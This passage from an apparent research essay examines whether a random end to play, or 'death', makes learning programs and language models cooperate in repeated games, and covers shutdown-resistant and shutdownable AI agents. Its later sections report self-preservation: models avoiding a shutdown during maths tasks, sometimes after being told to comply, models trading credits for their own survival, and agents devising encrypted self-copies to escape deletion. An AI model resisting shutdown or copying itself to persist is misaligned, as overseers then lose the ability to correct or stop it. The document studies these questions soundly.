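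In the table, cooperation with a reward of 48 fell from 66 to 60 per cent as δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, because more programs learned the alternating pattern, which is cooperative only half the time. Kasberger and colleagues add that other researchers have seen Q-learners cooperate even with no memory of the last round, when they can't punish anyone and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. We therefore can't tell from the cooperation rate alone whether a program cooperates to protect its future payoffs, and we also need to see what it does after a defection.

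A second version of the experiment is closer to play that ends at random. The same two programs played many games whose length depended on δ, as in experiments with people, and cooperated about as much as before. This fits the calculation above, in which a random stop and a discount factor give the same average target.

In a third version, ten programs changed partners after each game, and cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40. When the programs cooperated, they mostly used grim trigger. Changing partners seems to have mattered more than replacing a discount factor with a random stop. But ten programs also take longer to converge than two, and Kasberger and colleagues say the longer training might explain part of the difference.

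Liu ran Q-learners in a population where programs died and successful ones were copied with small changes. Their cooperation rate rose from about 4 per cent at δ = 0.5 to about 32 per cent at δ = 0.9. The gap was roughly ten times the typical variation between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Liu doesn't give the payoffs, so we can't say how far either value of δ was from the threshold. The experiment varied the chance of another round, not the death rate, so it is further evidence that Q-learners respond to the length of a game but doesn't show that mortality made them cooperate.

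### A language model that knew the game

A language model usually gets its information about how a game ends from a sentence in its prompt. Its training data also includes a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so it may repeat the play recommended there without reasoning about the game.

Liu gave the repeated prisoner's dilemma to a frontier language model without naming it. The model cooperated in nearly every round at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, whereas Liu's Q-learners and the people in earlier experiments responded to that difference in δ.

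The language model did respond to a known last round. Liu measured how much more players defected near the end, and the effect was about 0.89 for the language model, 0.16 for the Q-learners and roughly zero for simple reciprocal strategies. The language model's effect fell to exactly zero when Liu removed the name of the game and gave the moves neutral labels, so the first result alone does not show that the model understood the incentive to defect at the end.

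The incentives were the same in both versions, so a player who compared payoffs and counted the remaining rounds would have had the same reason to defect near the end, whatever the moves were called. Liu concludes that the model recognised a familiar game and played it in the usual way. This could also explain its steady cooperation at both values of δ, since the best-known advice about repeated games is to cooperate.

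This part of the study used only three runs, all with the same result for the unlabelled game. Three runs of one model can show that the wording sometimes matters this much, but not how often. Removing the labels may also have made the rules harder to follow. Liu reports that the same model contributed nothing in a public goods game, probably because the software misread its answers, so technical faults are a real possibility here. The relabelling was also tested only in games with a known end. Testing neutral labels with several values of δ would tell us more about random endings.

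### GPT-4 in games of ten rounds

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had several older models play games of exactly ten rounds and stated the length in the prompt. Their basic prompt used arbitrary letters such as J and F for the moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, and a player who defected against a cooperator scored 10.

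Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, including the last. GPT-4 also cooperated throughout with a partner that always cooperated, though defecting in the last round would have earned it 2 more points. But when a partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, a strategy close to grim trigger.

Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 didn't change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied the probability of continuing. They suggest that it may lack a mechanism for backward induction and long-term planning. Liu's result suggests another possible explanation, that a game with arbitrary letters may be less likely to prompt a model to recall the standard lesson about last rounds. Comparing the two experiments can't show which explanation is right because they used different models.

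Other changes to the prompt did affect GPT-4. It cooperated again after a defection when told that other players sometimes make mistakes. When told instead that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. GPT-4 could evidently use information about its partner, though it made little use of information about the ending.

An earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' paper found much the same with GPT-3.5, whose cooperation rate didn't change with δ or with the reward for mutual cooperation.

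### Tournaments with three chances of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance of ending more widely, and one of their models responded strongly. They used the same payoffs as ours in tournaments between language models and ten fixed strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Before every move, the prompt gave a model the rules, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after that round, and an instruction to maximise its total score.

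The chance of ending was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With our payoffs, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium at the first two values but not the third. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Chance of ending | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
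| 75% | – | – | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when play was expected to end very soon, as the theory implies. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini seemed to cooperate more under that condition.

Part of that rise may come from matches being shorter. When the chance of ending is 75 per cent, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with roughly one in ten when it is 10 per cent. A model that always opens by cooperating and sometimes retaliates later will have a higher cooperation rate in shorter matches, even if its strategy hasn't changed. GPT-4o mini retaliated about five times in six when a partner exploited it and the match continued. But it should have changed its opening move and didn't. Shorter matches can't explain Gemini's fall to 2 per cent, since it must have started defecting from the first round.

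Both models had to explain each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified explanations mentioned how long the match might last, compared with three of GPT-4o mini's ten. GPT-4o mini once cited the 75 per cent chance and still cooperated, explaining that this "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds".

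Payne and Alloui-Cros take the explanations as evidence that the models' reasoning guides their choices. The results from the middle condition, where the chance of ending was 25 per cent, give this some support. Gemini cooperated in 63 per cent of moves where it mentioned the length of the match and 82 per cent where it didn't. When the chance was 10 per cent, the rates were almost the same, at 87 and 85 per cent. However, a model could also mention the ending to justify defecting, rather than defect because of it.

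Unlike Liu, they didn't test whether a model that recognised the game would behave differently if the familiar features were removed. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are standard, and some explanations mention the prisoner's dilemma by name. Gemini may have worked out that a 25 per cent chance of another round was too low, or recognised something close to the one-round game and recalled that players should defect in it. Testing several values of δ just above and below 1/2 would help distinguish these possibilities, because general advice about long and short games doesn't include the threshold.

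### What the evolutionary step can't tell us

Each tournament had five phases and began with 24 players, two of each kind. Every player met every other. The researchers then replaced low scorers with copies of high scorers. To set the new number of each kind, they divided its average score per move by the average for all kinds, squared the result and multiplied it by the current number of players of that kind. They then rounded these numbers and adjusted them to total 24.

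The final populations looked very different:

| Chance of ending, newer models | Population in the fifth phase |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 copies of a strategy that infers its opponent's type, 3 of GPT-4o mini, 2 of Gemini and 12 others |
| 25% | Still 2 of everything |
| 75% | 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a tit for tat that opens by defecting |

The copies don't learn from earlier phases, so the selection in this table shows only which kinds of player scored well against the others. A model's response to the chance that play ends appears in its moves.

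A model's moves depend partly on its opponents. In a separate tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash played mainly against other language models and cooperated 93 per cent of the time. This was 7 percentage points more than in the ordinary tournament with the same chance of ending, a difference nearly as large as the 8 points between the 10 and 25 per cent tournaments. Because the opponents change from phase to phase, a change in a model's average cooperation can come from the chance of ending, its opponents or both.

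The population in the 25 per cent condition, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call an "Equilibrium Sweet Spot", may have stayed the same because of rounding, not because it had reached a balance. By their formula, a kind with two players must score about 12 per cent above the average before rounding gives it a third player, and about 13 per cent below before it loses one. Smaller differences leave the population unchanged. They also ran each main condition only once, so we can't tell how much of any result was luck.

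Players disappear between phases because they scored badly, so selection here comes from payoff-linked death, not random death. The random end stops a match for both players at once, and both then go on to the next match. GPT-4o mini vanished from the 75 per cent tournament because its rivals exploited it. This shows that cooperating can be dangerous when a match is likely to end soon, but it does not support the idea that a higher chance of ending promotes cooperation.

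The software also stopped any match that reached 30 rounds. At a 10 per cent chance of ending, just under 5 per cent of matches would get that far. In theory, a limit that both players know about can destroy cooperation, but Payne and Alloui-Cros don't list this one among the things they told the models.

### Telling models that a game has no end

Another experiment, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tests whether gossip can keep self-interested language models cooperating. It compares games that have a known end with games that have no end, and its results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are close to the theory. In the main game, nine agents meet in changing pairs, and one agent in each pair can give up 1 point so that the other gets 5. No pair meets twice, so nobody can return a favor directly.

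In half of the conditions, the recipient then sends everyone a message about what the donor did. In theory, this record makes cooperation possible in an endless game if agents value the next round at least 0.2 times as much as the current one. If everyone knows which round is last, agents should refuse to give, with or without the messages.

Without gossip, none of the four reasoning models gave anything in either the finite or the endless version. With gossip, they remained mostly uncooperative when the game was known to end after 36 rounds. In the endless version, their cooperation rates were 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, 98 for o4-mini, 73 for Kimi-K2 and 69 for Qwen3. The ordinary chat models fitted the theory less well. GPT-4o mini gave 23 per cent of the time in the finite game without gossip, where giving could bring no return, and some chat models cooperated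 a lot in the finite game with gossip.

The two versions differed in how the prompt described the future. The "endless" game stopped after the same 36 rounds, and the agents had a discount factor of 0.99. At least some models from 2025 therefore changed their behaviour a great deal when told that a game would continue indefinitely. They responded much more clearly than GPT-4 did, although in a different game.

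The agents' prompts, however, described backward induction and another method for finding subgame-perfect equilibria. When the researchers removed these descriptions from the endless game with gossip, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated fully, while Kimi-K2 and Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated less. The test covered only the endless game, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have defected without the descriptions when the end was known.

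The experiment also never ended play at random. Agents in the endless version valued later rewards slightly less, with a discount factor of 0.99, but faced no chance of play stopping. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would have given less if the chance of another round had fallen to 0.5, or stopped giving once it fell below 0.2.

### Agents that run out of energy

In all these games, a language model faces at most the end of a match. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world in which an agent can lose its ability to act while the others carry on. Five small open models share this world for up to 30 rounds. Generating text uses energy, and larger models use more for each piece of text. Agents gain energy by answering exam questions correctly, and they gain more for harder questions. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down and can return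 only if another agent donates energy to it.

The prompt told every agent to try to survive. One version also told agents to maximise their own energy, and the other told them to maximise the energy of the whole group.

| | Own energy | Group energy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most generous agent's actions spent donating | 0% | 29% |
| Rounds active, 8-billion-parameter model | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Rounds active, 9-billion-parameter model | 5.2 | 10.4 |
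| Runs in which the most generous agent shut down | 0% | 40% |

With the selfish goal, no agent donated, even though the agents met repeatedly and could remember the last ten rounds. They could have insured each other, each reviving the others in the hope of being revived later. But the three smaller models never shut down in that version, so they had little need of insurance, and the two larger ones were poor partners because they earned back about half or less of the energy they spent.

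Agents given the group goal made donations, nearly all to the two larger models, and some donors shut down as a result. It isn't clear that this helped the group, because every agent in the cooperative version earned less energy than it used. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the donors were trying to preserve the group's ability to earn.

Without the extra charge on larger models for each piece of text, no agent shut down and none donated, whichever goal they had. Agents therefore seem to have donated in response to shutdowns, but in the main experiment they did so only when the prompt asked them to care about the group. This is closer to the change of motive in the first section's kindness example than to selfish players cooperating because they may meet again.

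Hansen and colleagues also made energy harder to earn by halving the number of available questions. Under the selfish goal, agents still donated nothing, and the three smaller models still survived every run. Under the group goal, the most generous agent donated slightly less often, 24 per cent of the time instead of 29, while some others donated more. They then gave agents a way to sabotage a question, using little energy, so that nobody could earn energy from it. Only one agent used it, four times, all under the selfish goal.

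This kind of pressure has had mixed effects in other simulations. Hansen and colleagues cite one in which the threat of elimination made debating agents too competitive and worse at their task, and another in which scarce resources led agents to form more cooperative social structures.

Scarcity in these experiments isn't a substitute for a random end. An agent in the Energy Society can see its energy falling and can save itself by writing less or choosing easier questions. Its risk of shutting down also depends on the size of its model, and a donation can reverse a shutdown. Halving the number of questions also changes how much agents can earn and how often they compete for the same question, so any change in cooperation might have nothing to do with the risk of shutting down.

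A random end would instead give every agent the same chance of stopping each round, whatever it had earned. The researchers could test this by switching agents off at random, at the same rate as they now run out of energy, and leaving the questions and rewards unchanged. If donations then disappeared under the group goal, something specific to running out of energy probably caused them, such as agents being able to see who was in trouble. If donations continued, the chance of losing a partner might be enough to cause them.

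## What would count as death for an AI agent, and would it change what the agent does?

The standard theory assumes that a dead player never comes back, that a living one remains the same player from round to round, and that it cares about its own later points. People mostly fit these assumptions, but an AI agent may violate any of them, depending on how it ends. In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, for example, an agent that shuts down can start again if another agent donates energy.

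### Four ways for an agent to end

A language model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many instances can run on the same weights at once, each working from its own text, called its context, which includes any memory of earlier rounds.

| What happens | What is left | Whose later points are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation or process ends | The weights, and perhaps a saved context | The same agent's, if somebody resumes it |
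| The agent loses its memory | The weights | Those of an instance that can't recall the earlier rounds |
| The operator deletes the weights | Records, and any copies held elsewhere | A copy's, or nobody's |
| A copy or successor takes over | The role, and perhaps the weights and memory | The replacement's |

If the operator saves the context and reloads it later, ending a process is only a pause. An agent that loses its memory can still be punished for what it did before, because its partners may remember. But the threat of punishment deters the earlier instance only if it cares what happens to the later one.

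Deleting an agent's weights is closest to ordinary death if no copy exists. The long-running agents in *OpenLife* (2026) devised a scheme in which an encrypted copy of an agent could move elsewhere once the group agreed that its host had died.

When an AI agent is replaced, it also matters whether others treat the replacement as the same player. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) suggests that the continuity of an AI's character may matter separately from the continuity of the system that has it. Partners might therefore keep trusting or punishing a successor, even if its predecessor had no interest in how the successor fared.

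We can add that interest to the usual calculation. Suppose two agents each survive a round with probability s, and a successor takes over the place and record of any agent that dies. If each agent values its successor's points at w times its own, the next round carries a weight of

s + (1−s)w.

With s = 0.4 and our payoffs, agents that care nothing for their successors can't sustain steady cooperation, because the weight they put on the next round is below 1/2. Agents that do care about their successors can sustain it if w is at least 1/6. At w = 1, death makes no difference to their choices.

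### Whose future does a model care about?

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) measured something close to w in GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. In the prompt, they told each model that it was one of many instances that earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for computing power. An instance whose balance fell below zero would never run again, and its context would be lost. The model then chose how to divide tasks and pay between itself and another instance.

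GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other instance's credits as highly as its own if the prompt called that instance its "continuation" or "fork", or said the two had similar goals. It valued other instances' credits less.

In another choice, the model had 9 credits. It could earn 1 more, just enough to survive, or shut down so that the other instance received 10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted shutdown for a continuation but almost never for a fork, although the prompt described both as having the same weights and context. A single w therefore can't describe this model, since it valued a fork's credits fully but almost never shut down to benefit one.

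It was also often willing to let its continuation shut down in exchange for 100 credits for itself. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it acted roughly as if it were maximizing the two instances' combined credits. The death of one instance matters little to such an agent if the other carries on.

Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other instance's credits as highly as its own. It accepted its own shutdown to keep others running and refused offers that would shut them down. The main exception was an instance that spent its spare resources on video games. The threat of losing future points would give an agent like this little extra reason to cooperate, because it already cares about the others. GLM 5.3 behaved more like GPT-5.6 Sol, though it showed some concern for keeping every kind of partner running.

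Perrault and Wilder also told the models that future partners would see their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol then gave other instances more credits and more of the tasks it preferred, but was no more willing to accept its own shutdown. Claude Fable 5.1's choices hardly changed. The shift in GPT-5.6 Sol's choices suggests that it gave some weight to how later partners would treat it.

When the prompt instead described a repeated evaluation that rewarded each model for its own credits, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less generous, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies. A few sentences in the prompt can therefore change what counts as a model's "own" future.

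Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't have stable dispositions of this kind, so the results may not carry over to other settings. In 19 per cent of sampled baseline responses, GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be artificial. The models also made single choices with known consequences, and the experiment didn't vary the chance of shutdown. It therefore shows which futures a model values but not how it responds to random death.

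### Does a death bind if someone can undo it?

Liu holds that a reversible death doesn't constrain an agent. Liu accepts that machines can learn from human writing how people behave near death, and may imitate their urgency or leave something for a successor. But in Liu's view, death fully affects a machine's motivation only if the machine can't escape dying too.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* describes a proposal called "mortal computation", in which an agent's persistence depends on the particular hardware that runs it. Death would then be harder to escape, because someone would have to preserve the machine itself and not just a backup of the software.

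In the game theory, though, the agent's choices depend on how likely it thinks a return is. If an operator restores a dead agent before the next round with probability r, and its partner waits for it, the next round has a weight of s + (1−s)r. With s = 0.4 and a 1 per cent chance of restoration, the weight is 0.406, compared with 0.4 if death is permanent. A death that an operator could reverse but almost certainly won't can therefore affect choices as much as a permanent one.

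A higher chance of return also makes cooperation easier to sustain here, because it lengthens the expected future. Cooperation becomes harder if the operator can reverse a player's moves. Suppose you hand me 1 point, which grows to 3, and I promise to give you back 2. We both gain if I keep the promise. But if I can take it back after receiving the point, you have no reason to hand the point over.

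Liu's trust experiment tests this second kind of reversal. Simple learning programs played a game in which one player could invest and the other could commit to honouring the investment. When commitments were final, investment was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and players honoured nearly all their commitments. When players could roll a commitment back, investment fell to about 0.05. The result supports Liu's claim that agents with reversible actions can't make binding promises, but the experiment didn't vary whether players could die.

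Three other experiments bear more directly on death. The table separates what Liu built into them from what the programs did.

| Question | What the design fixed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents provide for a successor? | Whether the agent itself could escape death through copying | Costly provision was about 0.95 without escape and 0.05 with it |
| Does loss produce a shared record of skills? | Whether a dying agent's skills passed to a copy or survived only in an outside record | Newcomers given only the record scored 0.93 after loss and 0.50, no better than chance, after copying |
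| Does costly record-keeping evolve? | The cost of leaving a record, and whether death destroyed skills | On average, loss and copying gave almost the same result |

In the first of these, an agent watched others die and leave something for their survivors. Agents learned the pattern equally well whether or not they could escape death, but only those that couldn't escape usually gave something up to provide for a successor. The difference remained when Liu removed the references to death, so the agents weren't just responding to a familiar word.

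That doesn't show that the programs came to care about their successors. A copied agent's successor might already have its skills, in which case giving something up to leave it more would be a waste. Liu doesn't report the rewards for providing, so we can't tell how much of the behavior the programs discovered and how much the rewards had already determined.

The results of the second experiment depended even more on its design. Individual agents were about equally skilled in both populations, at 0.93 with copying and 0.92 with loss. But the model assumed that the copying population wrote nothing down, since it had no need to, so newcomers had no record to learn from. Liu acknowledges that this contrast comes from the model's structure, not from agents choosing to share what they knew.

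The third experiment let that choice evolve. Agents inherited a tendency to leave records at some sacrifice to themselves, and more successful agents had more offspring. Loss gave record-keeping a detectable advantage only when the task was too hard to relearn within a lifetime, and even then only at one level of difficulty and not at a neighbouring one. Newcomers could usually relearn the skill, so the benefit of a record rarely made up for the sacrifice. This counts against the idea that death by itself makes agents help those who come after them, although Liu's results show that a population whose members die needs some way of passing on what they know.

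### A reason to cooperate is also a reason to resist shutdown

A random end can lead a self-interested agent to cooperate because the agent always has possible future payoffs to lose. Those payoffs also give it a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

Agents that gain more from cooperating have more reason to resist shutdown. With δ = 0.9, two players who cooperate can each expect 30 points. If one of them could block shutdown once, removing the 10 per cent risk of ending after the current round, it would gain a tenth of 30, or 3 points, which is as much as it earns from a round of cooperation. If the pair were stuck in mutual defection, it would gain only 1 point.

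An agent with a reason to resist shutdown may still not resist it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying active helps with many goals, but an agent may have several goals at once, and respect for human wishes could outweigh the others.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When told to comply, o3 and GPT-5 avoided it 2 per cent of the time or less, but Grok 4 still avoided it 72 per cent of the time.

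In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models that the shutdown would erase them so that a more capable system could replace them, and the models stopped resisting. A model acting to preserve itself should have resisted more. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests agents by inserting shutdown requests into records of their work, found that agents' stated reasons for not complying included putting the task first.

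Current models may therefore resist shutdown to finish what they are doing. A model like this could be hard to switch off and still not care about later rounds of the game. A random end encourages cooperation only if agents care about those rounds, so the designers would then have a model that resists shutdown without the cooperation a random end is meant to encourage.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

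*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a five-round life with 10 points to one with 8, but have no preference between either of these and any six-round life. With some further assumptions, it will never give up points to change its chance of being shut down at any particular time. In the earlier example, it wouldn't give up even 1 point to remove the 10 per cent risk, because doing so would leave it with fewer points at every length of life.

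Suppose the agent's partner uses grim trigger. Over a life of n rounds, the agent earns 3n points by always cooperating and n + 4 by defecting from the start. Defecting is better by 2 points in a one-round life, the two are equal at two rounds, and cooperating is better from three rounds on. Since neither choice is better at every length, the agent needs a way to weigh the possible lengths against each other.

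Thornley shows that, under further conditions, the agent adds up its expected points at each possible game length, weighted by numbers that designers can set during training rather than by the real chance of each length. In our game, it prefers steady cooperation to immediate defection if the average length under those weights exceeds two rounds, which is the same threshold as δ = 1/2 for an ordinary mortal player.

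If the agent gives each length 0.9 times the weight of the length before it, it will act as if δ were 0.9, even if its real chance of surviving each round is 1 per cent. If it gives equal weight to every length from one to ten rounds and none to longer ones, it is like a player facing a bounded random end. Two such agents, reasoning backward from round ten, would defect from the start.

Making shutdown more or less likely therefore wouldn't change how much these agents cooperate, but changing their training weights could. In principle, designers could give them the incentives that come with a long life without giving them a reason to prolong their lives.

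This applies only to the agent's own shutdown, which Thornley defines as receiving a particular signal. The agent still takes into account the actual probability that the match will end or the partner will leave while the agent stays active, so that probability would affect its behavior as the standard theory predicts.

Threatening to shut down an agent with same-length preferences wouldn't deter it. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn \$1 honestly or steal \$2, and it will earn another \$100 if it survives to the next step. Honest work gives it a 99 per cent chance of surviving, and stealing gives it a 1 per cent chance. An agent that maximised expected earnings would work, since working brings \$100 on average and stealing brings \$3. The agent with same-length preferences steals, because stealing earns it \$1 more whether or not it survives. Thornley replies that people could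 shut down a thieving agent and retrain it to dislike stealing. A partner can still deter the agent by refusing to cooperate in later rounds, since that lowers its score within a life of any given length.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested the training method on simple programs that collect coins on a grid. A program can make a run last longer by pressing a button. Within each series of runs, its reward shrinks when it repeats a run length it has already chosen often. It can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random.

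Ordinary programs learned to press the button almost every time, while the specially trained ones pressed it about half the time. The specially trained programs learned about as quickly as the ordinary ones and collected about 90 per cent of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 94 per cent for ordinary programs. This is some evidence against Thorstad's claim that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, but Thornley and colleagues note that advanced agents would differ from these programs in many ways. The programs faced no random shutdowns and had no partners, so the theory's prediction that they would cooperate under a random end remains untested.

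### Should anyone make artificial minds mortal?

*Mortal Machines* (2025) treats engineered death and forgetting as ethical choices as well as technical ones. If designers could create an artificial mind that mattered morally as much as a person and would never age as long as people supplied it with power and repairs, they could also build in an irreversible shutdown.

One argument for giving an artificial mind a limited lifespan is that people might otherwise be obliged to supply it with electricity and repairs forever, and a growing population of such minds could strain supplies. The limit could also be a safeguard, because a mind that seized power would otherwise never die of old age. The safeguard might fail if the mind removed the limit or copied itself before its lifespan ended.

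Mortality might also benefit the mind. Viktor Frankl thought that people who lived forever could put everything off and would have no reason to act now. But software need not procrastinate as humans do, and opportunities can pass even for someone who doesn't age. Bernard Williams thought that an immortal would eventually run out of things worth wanting, but Thomas Nagel suggested that an endless life could contain an endless series of new projects. A mind that grew tired of living might also be able to choose to stop, since not aging doesn't make death impossible.

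The main argument against built-in mortality is that if cutting a person's life short is wrong, imposing an end on a being that might otherwise have none seems at least as bad. Limiting the lifespans of some minds and not others would also be unfair. One could object that designing a mind to be mortal creates a different mind instead of harming the one that would have lived longer. But designers would still have to ask which mind would have the better life, and the same arguments would apply.

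The strongest reasons for making such minds mortal concern benefits to people more than to the minds themselves. Those benefits don't seem enough to justify killing a being with the moral standing of a person, though someone who thinks an immortal tyrant is likely might disagree.

Using random death to encourage cooperation would need a similar justification, and in the basic repeated game it would do harm without increasing cooperation. In Pei's model, shorter lives can support more cooperation, but deleting players' public records would change their moves in the same way without killing them.

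## What would a model have to show to support a claim about AI agents?

Showing that random death makes AI agents cooperate would require comparing them with agents that differ only in how their lives end. Suppose a company gives its agents a small daily risk of deletion and finds that they cooperate. They might have cooperated without that risk. They might also cooperate because the company kept copying the agents that did well, or because replacing an agent ended its old conflicts with others.

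### Making a fair comparison

A model has to compare the options that the claim is about. Comparing a random end with a known end of the same expected length can show whether a designer should replace a fixed lifespan with a random one. It can't show whether to make immortal agents mortal, which requires comparing a random end with no end.

A single-round game is a useful baseline. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that an AI agent may well face a copy of itself. It might then cooperate even in a single round, reasoning that the copy will probably choose as it does. If two copies cooperate as much in one round as in a repeated game, the prospect of meeting again isn't the cause. *CoopEval* includes this baseline, and all its models except GPT-4o, the oldest, nearly always defected in it.

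Next, the chance of death has to cross the point at which the theory predicts a change. *CoopEval* tried continuation probabilities (δ) of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and cooperation between fixed partners hardly changed. But all three values are above both the basic threshold for cooperation with those payoffs, 0.5, and the stricter one, about 0.67. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models would stop cooperating if δ fell below the thresholds.

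Testing only two values of δ can also mislead. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) used six values between 0.70 and 0.95 in a repeated trust game. Most models scored best at about 0.925, and above that the effect of a higher δ varied by model. Someone comparing only the top two values might have concluded that a longer future does harm. In groups, the change can be abrupt. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a social network model in which the number of players who can sustain cooperation suddenly drops from all to none as conditions gradually change.

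Researchers can also keep δ fixed and change the payoffs to move the threshold. With our payoffs, steady cooperation fails at δ = 0.4. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4.5, the basic threshold falls to 0.125 and the stricter one to 0.3, so cooperation becomes both possible and worth the risk. An agent that weighs the payoffs should respond to this change, but one that has only learned to defect in short games won't.

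### Separating death from what comes with it

A risk of death and impatience both make future rounds count for less. To separate their effects, a researcher could give agents in one group a 10 per cent chance of dying after each round, and guarantee agents in another group that play will continue but reduce the value of points by 10 per cent each round. Agents that care only about expected points would have the same incentives in both groups. If the groups behave differently, the risk itself or the way the prompt describes it affects their behaviour.

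Replacing an agent usually erases its memory, and that alone can change cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had language models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, so the record of past defections seems to have caused the drop.

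Agents that die often might cooperate more because the newcomers who replace them have no grudges. To separate the effect of death from the effect of lost memories, a model would need a control that either erases memories at the same rate without killing any agents or lets newcomers keep the memories of the dead.

Selection can have a large effect too. *CoopEval* scores a group of models from 0 per cent, where everyone defects, to 100 per cent, where everyone cooperates. An even mix of six models achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain, averaged over four repeated games. The chance of another round, δ, was fixed at 0.8. The figure rose to 99 per cent in a simulated population where higher-scoring models became more common, although δ and each model's behaviour stayed the same. In the single-round games, the same process lowered the score from 7 to 2 per cent. A researcher who removes low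 scorers must therefore compare the result with removing the same number at random.

Researchers also need to check what the agents have been told about when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a mistake of this kind. Its first version described a prisoner's dilemma with a hidden last round and a known limit of 15 rounds, but nobody had told the models about the limit. If they had been told, the theory would have predicted defection throughout, and their cooperation rates of about 90 per cent would have contradicted it. Since they had not, their cooperation could have been a reasonable response to a game with no known end.

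The opposite mistake is to call an end random when the agents can predict it, for example from a round counter or a random-number generator whose output they can reproduce.

### How often, and under what name

A proof that cooperation is an equilibrium doesn't say how often agents will reach it. *CoopEval* proves that four kinds of arrangement can all sustain cooperation, given a high enough δ where play repeats. In practice they did so to very different degrees:

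| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 32% |
| Changing partners, with the records of their past partners too | 23% |
| A mediator who can choose moves for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with agreed payments | 80% |

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium in all of them. The fuller records did no better than the simple ones, although in theory they make it easier to tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. When partners changed, cooperation was higher when the chance of another round was lower. A lower chance of another round should weaken the incentive to cooperate, so a researcher would need to find another explanation before attributing the cooperation to the risk of ending.

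The words in the prompt can affect a model's choices more than anything in the game. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated almost every time when the moves were named Cooperate and Defect, whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the moves Circle and Square, all four models switched to an irregular mixture of the two.

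In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten-round games with our payoffs and told each model to act strategically. Changing only the layout of that instruction, between a paragraph, a list and a table, moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points and another model's by 1 point. They conclude that a claim about *why* agents cooperate needs more robustness checks than an exploratory study does, and that a claim meant to guide policy needs still more.

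Wording is a particular problem for research on death, because "you may die after this round" is much more dramatic than "the game may end after this round". A prompt can also add moral pressure without changing any payoff. One version of the rules in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) replaces "Defect" with "Exploit the other person for personal gain". An experiment on mortality should describe the same odds both as a chance of dying and as a chance of the game ending, and should use neutral names for the moves in at least some games.

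### A possible experiment

Most of these checks fit into one experiment with five groups. All use our payoffs and tell each agent to maximise its own total. In three of them, the same two agents play until the game stops:

- exactly 10 rounds;
- a 90 per cent chance of another round, so 10 rounds on average;
- a 40 per cent chance of another round, so about 1.7 on average.

In the other two groups, each agent separately has a 63 per cent chance of surviving each round. Newcomers without memories replace the dead, survivors get new partners, and nobody can leave a living partner. In one group, new partners can see a survivor's record, including what earlier partners did, while in the other they see none of it.

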